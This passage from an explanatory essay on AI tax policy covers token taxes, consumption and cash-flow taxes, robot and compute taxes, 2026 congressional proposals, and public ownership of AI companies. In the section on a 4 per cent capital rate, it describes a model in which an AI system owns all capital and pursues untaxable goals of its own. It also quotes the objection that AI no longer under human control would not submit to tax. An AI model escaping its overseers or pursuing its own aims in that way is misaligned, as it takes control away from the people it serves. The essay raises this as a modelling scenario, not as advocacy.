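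The reply is that the government can tax what the hotel sells, since guests still pay VAT on their rooms. The hotel's saving of €36,000 goes to guests as lower prices or to its owners as profit, and either group pays VAT when it spends the money. Exempting business use also prevents taxes from accumulating along a supply chain. If a farm, a mill and a bakery all paid tax on their AI, the price of bread would include all three taxes, and a large company could avoid some of them by doing all three jobs itself.

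This is a good defence of exempting business use, but it supports a general tax on spending rather than a token tax, which wouldn't apply to a hotel guest's bill. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026) discloses that Korinek, who also supports the exemption, is an unpaid member of the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. But the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published the standard version of the argument in 1971, long before today's AI companies existed.

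The sums are small even if business use is taxable. The writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. A 10 per cent tax on all of it, including sales to businesses and to customers abroad, would raise $10 billion a year. Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 budget year:

10 billion ÷ 5.2 trillion = 0.2 per cent

A 10 per cent tax on the roughly $100 billion of AI sales that Todd counted would raise about $10 billion, which the federal government collects in about 17 hours. Wenger estimates that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue, or roughly $3.5 trillion. To replace a tenth of that, the tax would need $3.5 trillion of AI sales, 35 times Todd's figure. If sales tripled every year, they would reach that level in a little over three years, so a tax that hardly matters now could matter later. But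 Irwin and colleagues would tax only sales to private customers, and those would have to grow even more.

A bill in Congress takes the opposite approach to business use. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, AI companies would owe 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens they process or 3 per cent of their AI sales, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise once unemployment exceeded 5 per cent. According to an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, the bill taxes the larger amount to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

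The bill would also tax a company that runs an open-weight model itself, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Tax inspectors would then have to establish why a firm's workforce has shrunk, which is hard if the firm has dismissed nobody and just stopped replacing people who leave.

The revenue would pay for jobs such as building houses and caring for children and old people. Based on Todd's figure, the lowest rate would raise at most $3 billion a year, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each, or one for every 30 missing white-collar jobs. Tying the rate to unemployment is clever but imprecise. The bill's measure counts people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs, but not those who retire early or go back to college, so the rate could stay low while AI reduced hiring. It could also rise in a recession that had nothing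 to do with AI.

### Tax spending first and AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood would use a token tax on private customers only as part of a broader tax on consumption. They prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25 per cent tax on prices, somebody who earns $100 can buy goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax, as if the government had taken 20 per cent of the wage. Somebody who lives on an inherited fortune also loses a fifth of its buying power, but would pay nothing under a tax on wages.

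Such a tax need not hurt the poor if the government shares out the revenue. Suppose one household buys goods worth $20,000 before tax and another buys goods worth $200,000. A 25 per cent tax raises $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second. If each household receives half of the total, or $27,500, the poorer one gains $22,500 and the richer one loses the same amount.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its current taxes, including state and local ones. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that usually argues for lower taxes, also favours a shift towards consumption taxes. Muresianu argues in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the shift would be worthwhile however AI develops. Voters may be harder to persuade, given that British newspapers reacted badly to Ansell's far smaller proposal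 for working pensioners.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption to taxing the normal return on capital, the return investors need to make an investment worthwhile. A tax on that return takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. At 5 per cent a year, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. If a 40 per cent tax reduces the return to 3 per cent, the $100 grows to only $243. People may then save less, leaving the economy with fewer machines and buildings. A consumption tax takes the same fraction whether people spend the money now or in thirty years.

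Economic rents are different, because investors would go ahead without them. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax rents heavily both before and after AGI. One way is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct an investment in full at once and then taxes everything the investment brings in. Suppose the rate is 30 per cent and a company invests $100 million in a data centre. The deduction saves it $30 million, so its net investment is $70 million. If the data centre brings in $105 million, the company keeps $73.5 million, a return of 5 per cent, the same as without the tax. If the data centre brings in $200 million because the company has a monopoly, the government collects $60 million.

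For this to work, the government also has to pay out when companies lose money and distinguish rent from the reward for taking a risk. If ten laboratories each spend $10 billion and only one succeeds, the winner needs a very large profit for the gamble to have been worthwhile. A tax that treated all that profit as rent would discourage others from trying. Land and radio spectrum are easier to tax, since a high tax can't reduce their supply.

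### Why the rate on AI capital might be 4 per cent

Taxes on household spending would fail if AI systems eventually used most of what the economy produced to expand themselves. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version in which an AI system owns all the capital. It spends some of the output on its own goals, which the government can't tax. The government taxes the rest to support people, and the AI system reinvests what remains. Taxing too much now would reduce later revenue, just as cutting too many trees in a forest now leaves less wood for later.

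In the simplest version, the best rate depends only on people's patience. If they value consumption next year at 96 per cent of the same consumption this year, it is

1 − 0.96 = 4 per cent a year

Suppose the capital starts at 100 and grows to 120 in a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow further. A 20 per cent tax gives them 24 but leaves only 96, so the capital shrinks. After about nine years, the lower rate brings in more each year than the higher one.

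The rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not just its income, so it is heavier than it sounds. In this example, 4.8 is nearly a quarter of the year's growth of 20. The 4 per cent also depends on the assumption that two effects of growth cancel out. Fast growth is a reason to wait, since the forest will be bigger, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less. With a more standard assumption about how willing people are to wait, the second effect is stronger. For capital that grows by 20 per cent a year, the best rate becomes

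1 − √(0.96 ÷ 1.2) = 11 per cent

The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. He asks why AI systems that people no longer controlled would let anyone tax them. He thinks taxing capital would be easy if people were still in control, because most countries already do it. The model is therefore most useful for a world in which AI systems do nearly everything but still obey tax law.

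### Robots, computing and profits

Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing robots and computing power would be a mistake in the early period because it makes production more expensive. Suppose a robot can do a job for $50 and a person can do it for $60. A $15 tax on the robot raises its cost to $65, so the employer hires the person. The job now costs $10 more, and the government collects nothing from the tax because nobody uses the robot. A tax on the finished product would raise money whether a robot or a person did the work.

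Other economic models give robot taxes some support, and *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, a temporary robot tax is worthwhile while displaced workers can't yet move to other industries. In the other, governments should subsidise robots when they are new and tax them once they become cheap and inequality grows. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that such a tax could also steer inventors towards machines that help workers. This steering works only while labour is still quite valuable, so it can't be a permanent answer to AGI.

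Governments have trouble defining a robot. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who asks, "What counts as one robot?" A dishwasher, for example, also replaces human work. Syed and colleagues would instead measure how much people, AI and robots each contribute to a task and tax the machines' part. But if a lawyer corrects an AI's draft and neither could have done the job alone, there is no obvious way to divide the fee between them. South Korea's "robot tax", often called the world's first, avoided the problem because it only reduced a tax credit for firms that invested in automation.

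Computing is easier to measure but can move abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a tax on rented computing would encourage large firms to build their own data centres. The think tank ITIF opposes the idea in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), which traces it to Bill Gates's 2017 call for a robot tax. Data centres could be taxed more simply on their metered electricity use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to that use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

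Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a special tax on AI cannot both raise a lot of money and slow AI down much, because a tax heavy enough to reduce AI use sharply would leave little to tax. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily, for example by ending heirs' exemption from tax on past gains. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), IMF economists likewise opposed special taxes on AI and favoured stronger taxes on capital income.

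Supporters of these taxes say that the present system favours machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the effective tax rate in the United States is around 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment and software. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, replies that employers can deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. That is true, so a company's own tax bill falls by the same amount whether it spends $100,000 on a salary or on software. But the salary also brings in about $28,000 of federal payroll and income tax for a single employee at 2026 rates, or 26 per cent of what the employer spends, while the software brings in only the tax on whatever its maker earns.

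OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). The companies that sell them chips and computing are highly profitable, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is more than seven times what the 10 per cent token tax would raise, though some of these breaks only delay tax. A token tax would raise money even from companies that make losses, though it would increase those losses if the companies couldn't pass it on to customers.

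### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed taking shares instead of money. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, according to Zaretsky's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. In the version its academic supporters describe, companies would issue new shares to a public fund. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving existing shareholders with half of the company.

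The idea comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends its legality by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The article values the government's stake at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 3 per cent a year, the rate Norway uses for its oil fund, it would provide $210 billion a year, or about $600 for each American. Paying every American $1,000 a month, as in the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), would cost over $4 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years, unless AI shares rose enormously.

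Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership of shares in AI companies as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the shares should gain value just as revenue from wage taxes falls, and if it doesn't, the government can still tax wages. The insurance fails if competition keeps AI companies' profits low, because wages could then collapse without the shares gaining much value.

The one-time tax would not discourage investment that companies had already made. But investors who had lost half their shares might expect to lose more later and fund the next laboratory in another country. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical for this reason and suggest that governments use tax revenue to buy shares instead. Investors would accept that more readily, but a government that paid the market price would need $7 trillion to acquire the same stake. Companies could also promise in advance to give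 away part of any extraordinary profits, which is known as a windfall clause. This costs taxpayers nothing, but the companies decide how much to promise.

A government that held half of every large AI company would also have a reason to protect its investment, since it would lose money whenever it restricted those companies. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) reports Bearer-Friend and Polcz's answer that a fund created by Congress would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules and more accountable than the government's recent investment in the chipmaker Intel. Such rules can stop an official from profiting personally, but the government would still want the dividends.

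### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes most of the federal proposals. Senator Mark Kelly introduced another in September, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

| Sponsor | Month in 2026 | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | June | Give a public fund half the stock of large AI companies |
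| Warner | July | Stop data centres from deducting their investment at once |
| Wyden | August | Do the same, and tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators |
| Casar | August | Tax tokens or AI sales, at a rate that rises with unemployment |
| Salinas | August | Charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity |
| Kelly | September | Make companies that benefit most from AI pay into a fund for workers |

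Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. This implies that data centres use 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Even if electricity use had tripled, the tax would bring in about $5 billion, or 0.1 per cent of federal revenue. It is much better suited to its purpose of helping communities near data centres than to replacing income tax.

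Ending the immediate deduction for data centres would raise more, at least at first, but Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation warns it could drive data centres overseas. Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Revenue without leverage

A state funded by AI taxes would be much like one funded by oil. Suppose AI taxes provided two-thirds of federal revenue, as taxes on labour do now, and five companies paid equal shares. Each company would supply about 13 per cent of federal revenue. The government would have to listen to each of them, but would lose no revenue if a million unemployed people stopped cooperating. The companies might not keep their influence. Oil-producing governments took over foreign oil companies in the 1970s, but most of those governments did not then share power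 with their citizens.

A consumption tax such as a VAT at least makes everybody a taxpayer, and it could draw people into politics, as the property tax did in Kananga, if they noticed they were paying it. But somebody who receives $20,000 a year from the government and pays $4,000 of it back in VAT still costs the government $16,000. Refusing to pay the tax would be a weak threat, because the government could reduce the $20,000.

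Weinzierl argues that taxes also make people accept an economic system as legitimate, and he thinks this may matter more than the investment a capital tax discourages. He doubts that a basic income would be enough, and he would subsidise work, including meaningful work that is badly paid today. Subsidised jobs restore bargaining power only if somebody needs the work. If the government pays people just to keep them busy, it saves money when they strike. Carers for the elderly, whose jobs Casar's bill would fund, would have more power because people would feel the effects of a strike the same day.

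Public ownership gives the government votes in company decisions as well as revenue. Under Sanders's bill, a commission would appoint members to each company's board in proportion to the government's stake, according to Reason. These members could vote only to further certain aims, such as worker welfare, public safety and the company's financial health. This would give the public more influence over AI than any tax would, as long as elections remained fair. If they didn't, whoever controlled the commission would have half the votes in every large AI company, whereas token and consumption taxes would give a bad government money but no direct control of AI.

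Governments could avoid that danger by giving the shares to citizens directly, an idea that Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. Citizens would then vote as shareholders and receive income from their shares. But people who need money tend to sell their shares. Russia gave nearly all its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies. The 1971 law that created Alaska's Native corporations prevented this by banning shareholders from selling for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban but let shareholders vote to lift it.
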